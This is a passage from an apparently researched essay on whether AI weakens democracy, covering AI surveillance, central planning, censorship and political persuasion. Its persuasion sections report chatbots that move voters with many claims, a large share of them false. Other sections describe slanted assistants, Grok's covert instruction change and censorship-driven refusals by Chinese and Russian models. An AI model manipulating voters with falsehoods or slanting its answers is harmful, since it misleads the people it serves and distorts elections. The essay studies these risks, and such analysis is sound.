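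Someone would also have to check that the AI follows the rule, has no hidden loyalties, and is the same version that inspectors tested. This check does little good if the ministry giving the orders can also retrain the AI. In the United States, the recent appeals ruling could make such safeguards harder to build, because the majority treated Claude's built-in restrictions as support for the designation. A supplier that builds AI to refuse unlawful orders could therefore face the same penalty if the department disagrees about what is lawful. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring such refusals by law.

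Law-following AI also offers less protection where the ruler controls the law. If a dictator can legalise repression by decree, the AI would carry it out without the reluctance that human police and officials sometimes show.

Emergencies are especially dangerous because they give governments extra powers and make courts more cautious. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *AI and Political Freedom* (Botvinick, 2026) warns that security crises could let governments abuse emergency powers, and that mass unemployment could make people more receptive to authoritarian appeals. Botvinick, who works at Anthropic and is a senior fellow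 at Yale Law School, wants to strengthen democratic institutions and give citizens richer ways to take part in politics.

Stronger institutions would help, because law-following AI needs independent courts and legislatures to decide which orders are unlawful. But institutions also need people or machines that will not use force against them. South Korea had a working legislature in December 2024, but it could vote to end martial law only because the troops sent to the building held back.

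## Can a state watch and plan well enough to rule without consent?

A ruler who finds opponents before they gather may never have to send troops against them. Until recently, no government could afford to watch a whole population closely enough to do this. Governments that tried to run everything from the centre also knew too little to do it well. AI has made surveillance much cheaper, and evidence from China suggests that it helps police prevent unrest. There is much less reason to think that AI lets a government plan well without free speech or markets.

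### From informers to machine reading

The Stasi, East Germany's security service, opened letters, bugged homes and recruited people to report on their friends and colleagues. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files. In a country of about 16.7 million people, that was one full-time employee for every 183 inhabitants, or one for every 60 if collaborators are included.

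Even this staff could follow only a small part of what people said. Suppose each person speaks and writes 20,000 words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, the output of six people. Reading everything would have taken about 2.8 million readers working every day.

The table gives a rough estimate of what the same job would cost today in a country of that size. It assumes that each employee costs $50,000 a year and that having an AI model read a million tokens costs $1. The token price is a round figure for illustration. Small models often cost less, and the best ones cost several times more. At four tokens for every three words, each inhabitant produces about 10 million tokens a year.

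| Method | What it requires | Cost per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stasi-sized staff watching selected people | 91,015 employees | $270 |
| People reading everything | 2.8 million readers | $8,300 |
| AI reading everything | 160 trillion tokens | $10 |

Even if tokens cost ten times as much, AI would read everything for about $100 per person, well below the cost of the Stasi-sized staff, so reading is no longer the expensive part. The estimate leaves out microphones, transcription, storage and the police who act on the results, and it doesn't account for how well the AI understands what it reads.

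### Why obscurity protected dissent

In 1989, the US Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a person's criminal record even though the individual entries were public. Anyone could have found them, but only by searching courthouses and police stations across the country. The court called this protection "practical obscurity".

Practical obscurity also protected dissidents, even where the law did not. Police could record who went into a meeting, who telephoned whom, and which cars were parked outside a church. But an officer had to notice these things, write them down and connect them with notes in other offices, so police saved the effort for people they already suspected. Someone who had never attracted attention could go to a first meeting at little risk, and opposition movements grow by recruiting such people.

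AI can remove this protection without any change in the law, by searching and connecting records that governments and companies already hold. This helps explain why Anthropic objected to the mass surveillance of Americans even when it would be lawful. In *Into the darkness?*, the philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) imagines a worse case, in which AI reads every political conversation as it happens and sends police to arrest the organisers. Smart heating readings might even reveal that a family is hiding somebody in the basement. This is conjecture, and it depends on AI being able to tell a conspiracy from ordinary grumbling among millions of people.

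### What facial recognition did in China

The best measurements of AI's effect on unrest come from the years before chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Police and other security agencies signed 28,023 of those contracts with facial-recognition companies.

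They first tested whether unrest leads local governments to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Some other local change, such as a growing economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the part of unrest predicted by local weather and by whether there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

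It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by looking at weather that usually makes unrest more likely. In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not significantly reduce unrest, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

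The reduction of a quarter is uncertain because it is statistically significant at the 5% level in two versions of the analysis but only at the 10% level in the other two. Governments also chose where to install the AI, so unmeasured differences between prefectures could explain part of the result. The conclusion that AI reduced unrest is therefore an inference from historical data, though a fairly strong one. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason China is politically stable.

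The study also found that police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. AI may therefore reduce the number of people who could refuse an order to break up a protest. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, AI companies had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. In this case, spending on political control supported innovation, although dictators have often had to choose between the two.

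### Too many false alarms

Facial recognition works best when police already know whom they are looking for. Picking out unknown dissidents from a whole population is much harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that rulers who attempt it face an unavoidable trade-off. A system that flags people on slight evidence sweeps up innocent people and angers them, while one that requires strong evidence misses real opponents.

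Because dissidents are rare, even an accurate surveillance system can flag far more innocent people than real threats. If b is the share of people who are real threats, s the share of threats the system catches, and f the share of innocent people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are real threats is sb/(sb + f(1−b)). Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system classifies 99% of each group correctly. In a population of a million, it catches 99 of the 100 threats but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 1% of the people it flags are real threats.

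Better AI can lower f, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 while still catching 98 threats. Cheap machine reading makes a second test affordable, but two systems that use the same data will often make the same mistakes.

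A dictatorship may also tolerate many false alarms. A security service as large as the Stasi would have about 5,500 full-time employees per million inhabitants, so 10,000 alarms per million would mean fewer than two cases per employee. The service could question everyone flagged if that many alarms came each year, but not if they came every day. Censors can tolerate even more mistakes, since deleting a harmless post angers people less than arresting them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photos and videos and automatically block sensitive ones.

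### When surveillance fails

Recent protests in China show that digital surveillance can help a state obstruct protest but does not always prevent it. China's "health codes", which Anastasopoulos and Lian discuss, gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic and kept people with red codes out of public places. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Such abuses added to public anger, and that November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against lockdowns and censorship. The government abandoned its main restrictions within weeks, then detained some of the protesters.

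Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras did not prevent an uprising in January 2026 that brought millions of people onto the streets in all 31 provinces. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, so it still needed people to do the shooting. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Russian police had more success in 2019, when they used facial recognition in the Moscow metro to identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a solo protest. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before.

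Anastasopoulos and Lian read these cases as evidence that surveillance changes how people resist but does not stop them. But all three governments are still in power, and there is little record of protests that surveillance prevented. The cases also fit the Chinese data, which mostly concern small local disputes. AI seems to reduce everyday unrest, but it has not prevented mass protests once people know that many others share their anger.

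AI already makes repression more effective. Police use it to identify protesters, and there is good statistical evidence that it reduced local unrest in China. But those data end before police could use capable language models. The claim that AI can find unsuspected opponents across a whole country remains a conjecture.

Surveillance can also affect people it never catches, because those who believe an all-seeing system is watching will censor themselves even if the system works poorly. Self-censorship makes a country easier to control, but it also hides what people think from their government.

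### Hayek and the planners

The second assumption is that no central authority can know enough to govern well. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that nobody ever has the data needed to calculate how best to use a country's resources, in reply to economists who thought a socialist government could do so if it had the data. Much of what matters in an economy is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes all the time.

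Markets use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it or look for substitutes, even if they don't know about the mine. A planner would have to find out about the mine, every use of tin and every possible substitute before telling manufacturers to do the same.

The debate began in 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that a government that owned all the factories would have no real prices and so no way to compare costs. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust. In the 1960s he added that computers could solve the pricing equations in less than a second.

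Lange was too optimistic about the calculation. Narendra Karmarkar's well-known 1984 method for solving such problems has a worst-case running time that grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables, so ten times as many goods would take about 3,000 times as long. Faster computers and good approximations make this less of an obstacle every year, and large companies already use software to plan the movement of millions of products.

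But those companies can look up the market price of nearly everything they buy, which a planner who had abolished markets could not do. Hayek's objection was also mainly about data, and AI helps with some of this because sensors and payment records now capture things that only a foreman or shopkeeper used to know. It helps less with what people have not yet decided or cannot put into words, and it does not stop them from lying. Soviet factory managers understated what they could produce so that planners would set them easy targets. An AI planner that relied on such managers' reports would receive the same false figures.

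### What frightened people conceal

Dictators have a worse version of this problem because telling them the truth can be dangerous. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, explains that they want to stop people from discussing their grievances, since discontented people who find each other may revolt. But they also want to know what those grievances are before a small incident sets off a large protest. These aims conflict, so some dictatorships run secret opinion polls or let citizens send petitions.

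Officials also hide information. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting infectious diseases. But when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities punished a doctor who had warned of it and, until important political meetings had ended, kept repeating that there were no new cases. The officials responsible for the information had reasons to withhold it, so better software would not have helped.

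East Germany shows that surveillance may do little to help a state rule without consent. The Stasi had a huge network of informers, yet the government still fell to mass protests in 1989, and citizens stormed the Stasi's headquarters the following January. Knowing who was unhappy did not help the rulers learn how to run an economy people would want to live in.

### Harari's claim and the reply

Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorship concentrates them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process so much information centrally, which he argues is one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. But machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy could put a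 billion people's records in one database and build better algorithms than a country with partial records on a million. Centralization, once a handicap for dictatorships, could then become their "decisive advantage".

Harari's best example is medicine. If a government ordered all its citizens to share their DNA and health records, its researchers would have an enormous advantage. This is plausible because fear doesn't change a person's genes. But people may alter a political opinion, a harvest report or a crime figure when somebody powerful will read it.

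*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that an algorithm that learns from distorted data repeats the distortion and can make it worse. If police train a system on arrest records, for example, it sends more officers to places where they already arrest many people. The officers then make more arrests, which seems to confirm that the system was right. Democracies have this problem too, but people there can complain, sue or vote. In a dictatorship the error may persist because officials and software share the same prejudices, and the ruler sees what looks like objective confirmation of his own beliefs.

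This argument was still untested in 2022. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, then tested it. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to rate how politically sensitive posts were. He found that censorship AI learns poorly from people who already censor themselves, because its training data rarely includes the language they might use in a crisis. The more censorship and repression there had been, the less accurate the AI was, according to his abstract, quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Adding more censored posts barely helped. A later version, Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

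The AI in Yang's experiment became significantly more accurate when he added Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese government could not delete them. A dictatorship can therefore overcome part of the problem by training its AI on text from free societies. Large language models make this easier because developers train them on text from all over the world.

A reader of Farrell's essay raises a different objection, that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good information about public opinion. Local officials and informers told it enough to stay in power. Bad information can cause terrible policies without bringing down the government responsible for them.

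### Language models under censorship

Later studies have tested whether censorship affects language models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models were about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse political requests about China than the same kinds of request about other countries. As a group, however, they did not clearly single out political requests for refusal more than American models did.

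*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about political figures from other countries. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, very often refused questions asked in Russian. Some of these refusals may not be censorship, since the researchers also counted a model saying it did not know the person as a refusal.

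These studies show only what the public can get from the models. A model may have learned a great deal about a forbidden subject before its developers trained it to refuse, and the state could use a version without that restriction. To test Harari's claim, researchers would have to compare how well models trained on censored data and models trained on uncensored data predict unrest or policy failures. Yang's experiment comes closest, but it measured how well AI recognises sensitive posts, and a government could be good at recognising them and still choose bad policies.

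AI might help a ruler most where it replaces reports from people who have reasons to lie. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35%. A ruler could use the same method to check local officials' figures. People may also tell an AI assistant things they would never post in public. If the state could read those conversations, it might learn what people really think, at least until they found out and became more careful.

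For planning, Harari's prediction is still a conjecture, and the experimental evidence against it is limited because it concerns censorship, not economic policy. But a dictatorship may not need the prediction to come true. Since the late 1970s, China has let markets set most prices while the party has kept its monopoly on power. The state gets much of the benefit Hayek described without giving its citizens a vote, and it can spend the proceeds on AI for the police.

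## Can voters still judge for themselves from shared facts?

Voters can remove a bad government only if they can find out what it has done. In text conversations, AI now changes people's political views more than expert human persuaders do, and some of the claims it uses are false. There is little evidence so far that this has decided a national election. Researchers know less about a slower change, in which a few companies' AI assistants answer a growing share of people's political questions.

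Voters have never been perfectly informed. Many American newspapers in the nineteenth century openly worked for a party, and the country still held elections. But three conditions helped voters judge for themselves. Convincing false evidence was expensive to make, so a recording could usually settle an argument about what a politician had said. Persuading people one at a time took human labour, which limited how much any campaign could do. People also heard about politics from many sources that did not all make the same mistakes.

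Democracy can function despite a lot of misleading advertising. It would have more trouble if voters could no longer tell whether a minister took a bribe, because the prospect of an election restrains politicians only if voters can learn of their misconduct.

### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Across 707 issues, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, relative to a control group. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42%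 of the effect of these GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Its results may differ from those of the study of nearly 77,000 people because it was done in the United States, but a sample that large can also detect differences that smaller studies miss.

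Chatbots can shift voters' support for a candidate, even though people might hold on to a candidate more firmly than to a view on housing policy. Hause Lin and co-authors tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Voters who talked to a bot for the other side moved towards its candidate, by 3.9 points in one camp and about 2.3 in the other. Sources disagree about which camp moved more. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, say it was Trump voters, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says it was Harris voters.

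The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposing voters by roughly 10 points, in samples of 1,530 and 2,118 people. The largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This suggests that AI is less persuasive when people already have a firm opinion, as most Americans did about Trump.

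Warmer feelings about a candidate do not always change a vote. About one in 25 participants in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, said they had changed how they intended to vote, and a third of the American effect remained after a month (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In a real campaign, people might be less guarded, or they might end the chat.

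Neither study compared AI with people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed participants' attitudes, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

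| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
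| AI | 6 models | Instructions to argue with information | About 12.9 |

No individual human did reliably better than the average AI. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, they gave about 15 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 than after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

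In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign would therefore get the most from such conversations in the last days before a vote, when opponents and journalists have the least time to respond.

Experiments now strongly support AI's advantage over humans in persuasion, but only among strangers who are paid to exchange text messages. Friends, doctors or politicians whom voters already trust may be more persuasive than the debaters in these experiments, as may anyone who can meet voters face to face.

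### Why the number of facts matters more than their truth

In the 2025 experiments in Britain, the most effective instruction to a model was to provide facts and evidence. This shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values worked less well. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point on average, although many people had expected AI to persuade by tailoring emotional appeals to each person. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

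Building persuasive AI also does not require a large company. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards in big developers' own products would not stop anybody from doing the same.

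The later contest with human experts helps explain why information works so well for AI. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the limit changed both speed and length, we can't tell which mattered more. It is also unclear whether each claim adds a little or a long list just makes it more likely that one claim suits the listener.

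An AI that persuades by making many factual claims will sometimes run out of true ones. In the 2025 study, 81% of claims were accurate overall, but the most persuasive systems were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The study also estimated that an AI combining every persuasive technique tested would make about 22 claims per conversation and get 30% of them wrong, compared with an average of 5.6 claims and 16% wrong. That is nearly seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

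AI does not seem to need falsehoods to persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. So an AI that stuck to the truth might persuade almost as well, at least where there are enough true points to make. But listeners do not penalize false claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accuracy then depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI, and a campaign has little reason to give up a convincing falsehood.

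The errors may also be more common on one side. In the *Nature* experiments, bots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones in every country, whichever model the researchers used.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

People's willingness to respond to evidence can make their beliefs more accurate when the evidence is sound. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in three rounds, responding to each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

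These results contradict the common view that facts cannot change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. One explanation is that few people who argue against a conspiracy theory know its details well enough to answer it, or have the patience to try. A 2025 follow-up experiment by Esther Boissin and co-authors found that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on special trust in machines. But the follow-up team included all three of the original researchers, so replications by unconnected groups would be more convincing.

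Conversations with AI can also lead people into false beliefs, as Costello and co-authors later reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). Whether these conversations leave the public better informed therefore depends on who gives the AI its instructions. Someone has to be willing to pay for a debunking chatbot, and the people who most need it have to agree to use it.

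Ordinary use of assistants gives more reason for optimism, because people start those conversations themselves. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), Lennart Luettgau and co-authors compared people who researched political questions with AI to people who searched the internet, and found that both groups learned about the same amount. That is reassuring about the models they tested, when nobody had told them to take a side.

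### Fabricated evidence and the liar's dividend

Politicians and swindlers faked photographs long before AI. Congress tried to pass a law against it in 1912, after a conman appeared with a doctored picture of himself shaking hands with President Taft, according to WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025). But a good fake used to take skill and time, and almost no one could make a convincing video of a politician speaking. Cheap tools can now produce one in minutes.

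A deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-made video, image or recording of something that never happened, can deceive people. It can also help guilty politicians, because once everybody knows that fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a large crowd waiting for Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated.

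In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing true stories as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real scandals in which politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another told supporters that opponents were behind the story.

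Both versions of the denial won back some support, including from people outside the politician's party, and both worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked when participants had read about the scandal in text, but mostly failed when participants had seen a video of it. Participants' general trust in the media did not fall.

The liar's dividend therefore occurs in experiments, but it does not necessarily require AI. Politicians could dismiss written reports as fake news well before deepfakes, and rallying supporters against the other side works without doubts about technology. AI matters most for video, where denial did not work in the experiments. These took place between 2020 and 2022, when people still had good reason to believe a video. If people stop believing videos, denial might start to work there too, and voters would lose one of the few kinds of evidence that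 partisans on both sides accept, though this is a conjecture.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, has a similar worry about the fake ads in the current campaign. She thinks the ads may be less likely to fool people than to make them doubt everything, including what is real, and stop paying attention (The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*).

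Cameras and phones can attach a digital signature to a recording as they make it, which lets others check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. These signatures are more useful against false denials than against fakes, because they can show that a genuine video is genuine. They will not help when someone records secretly on an old phone, or when a source has to remove identifying details to stay safe, and misconduct often comes out in these ways.

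### What happened in real elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many experts predicted that AI would disrupt them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that older influences, including politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more than AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, likewise argued that political misinformation was not mainly an AI problem. Even before AI, making a misleading message was easier than getting it in front of voters.

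Most people also vote for reasons that a message can hardly change, such as a party loyalty formed when they were young. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

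That review describes the technology and habits of 2024. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warned against mistaking a calm year for stability. Some alarming fakes appeared in 2025, but there was no clear case of AI changing a national result. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote, but a fake like that would be more dangerous in a close election.

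American campaigns used AI much more openly in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 than in 2024. In September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (The Standard, 2026) reports that by early October the project had found 220, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Both counts are probably too low, since no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. Still, $137 million is less than 1% of the $15 billion that Americans spent on the 2024 elections.

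Many of the fakes came from official campaigns. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading aloud posts he had actually written years earlier. It was labeled "AI generated" in small type in a corner. Another deepfake showed Senator Jon Ossoff saying he wouldn't know whether a government shutdown hurt farmers because he had only seen a farm on Instagram. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes both and reports that Republicans used deepfakes more often than Democrats, although California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, made many to mock Trump.

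Campaigns now run ads showing their opponents saying things they never said. The effect on votes is unknown, and the midterm results alone cannot show it, because campaigns chose where to run the ads. A fake could also backfire on the campaign that made it.

### Why the laboratory effects have not appeared at the polls

A video ad is a weak test of AI persuasion, because the strong effects come from conversation. In the experiments, people were paid to discuss politics for around ten minutes. Outside the experiments, hardly anyone wants to argue with a campaign's chatbot for that long, and those who do are probably more interested in politics and harder to persuade.

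Suppose 5% of voters have such a conversation shortly before an election and one in 25 of them switches candidate, as in the American experiment. Then 0.2% of voters would switch, and if they all moved from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 0.4 percentage points. That could have reversed the 2020 result in Georgia, where Joe Biden won by 0.24 points, but most elections have wider margins. If the rival campaign reached as many people with an equally persuasive chatbot, the effects would roughly cancel out.

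This balance could fail in several ways. One campaign might have much better AI, or be willing to tell more lies. The companies that make the best models could also decide which causes their AI will argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give those companies influence even if every campaign had equal access. Campaigns may also reach more voters. Some reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters, which costs very little per conversation and doesn't require the voter to make contact first. If AI accounts can also pass as ordinary citizens, people may discuss politics with a campaign without knowing it.

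Opposing campaigns' chatbots may cancel out each other's effect on the election result and still leave voters agreeing on fewer facts, if each chatbot tells its listeners several things that are untrue. A private conversation is also harder to contest than a television ad, because opponents and journalists never see it. For now this is conjecture, since so few voters have talked to campaign chatbots.

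### When a few assistants answer the questions

People may avoid campaign chatbots and still ask an assistant such as ChatGPT which candidate wants to cut their taxes. In a survey by a foundation linked to American political consultants, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about 40% had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source, but people can depend on a source they do not particularly trust if it is the first thing they see.

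Relying on one source is a problem even when that source is good. Suppose a voter checks a claim with five news outlets that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. The majority will be right 94% of the time. If all five took their answer from the same assistant, which was also right 80% of the time, the voter would be right only 80% of the time but would feel just as sure. Real news outlets copy each other, so their mistakes were never fully independent, but when millions of people ask the same few models, they come closer to relying on a single source.

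Competition between AI companies should give voters a range of views, but the companies' models seem to lean in similar directions. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models. An accurate answer can seem slanted because it favours one side, so perceived slant doesn't necessarily indicate error. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

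*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Yujin Potter and co-authors, suggests that such a slant can affect voters even when nobody asked the AI to persuade them. All 18 models in the study favored Biden over Trump in a simulated vote. When 935 registered voters discussed the candidates with three of the models, about a fifth of the Trump supporters became less supportive of him. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the direction and size of the slant may have changed.

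Chatbots' political bias can favour parties on both the left and the right. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of imaginary voters and asked which party each voter should choose. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. They almost never recommended some other parties, even to voters who agreed with those parties' positions. This test is especially useful because the chatbots' advice could be compared with a correct answer. A voter who followed such advice could choose a party that doesn't match their views, even if no one had tried to mislead them.

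A company can also change its assistant's answers for everyone at once. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. The change was so clumsy that users noticed within hours. A small adjustment to how an assistant describes one candidate would be much harder to spot, and people with access to the instructions could make it without persuading any editors or reporters to cooperate.

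Outsiders are also trying to influence the answers. Run for Something, a progressive group, has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests ways to change them, and a conservative organisation studies which sources the models cite most. Campaigns have always courted newspapers, but readers could compare one paper's coverage with a rival's, whereas users of an assistant see only the answer to their own question.

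Regulators and researchers could repeat the Dutch test before every election and publish the results, and companies could publish the instructions they give their assistants. Both measures would make it riskier for a company to slant its assistant deliberately. Labeling messages as AI-generated is less promising, because researchers have not found that labels make the messages less persuasive.

Enforcing neutrality is harder, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order covers only government purchases, but developers may prefer to train one model for both the government and the public. A government with that influence over a few assistants could affect what voters learn about its record, which it could not easily do when voters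 got their news from hundreds of separate newsrooms.

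## Can institutions still tell who is speaking and count each person once?

Elections can still count each person once because officials keep a register of voters and give each voter one ballot. Public consultations, letters to lawmakers and online debates rarely have such a check. The effort of producing fakes used to limit their number, but AI has removed most of that effort. Fake comments flooded one American regulator before capable language models existed, and officials in many countries now report surges that they attribute to AI. It is much less clear whether any of this has changed what governments do.

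### What a letter used to show

Economists call an action a costly signal when the money or effort it takes makes it believable. A letter to an official was a costly signal when it took an evening to write. If an evening is worth $60, 20,000 letters represent $1.2 million of effort, more than most groups would pay to fake them. A language model that costs $10 per million tokens can write 20,000 different 300-word letters for about $80, so an official who receives them can conclude only that somebody was willing to spend that much.

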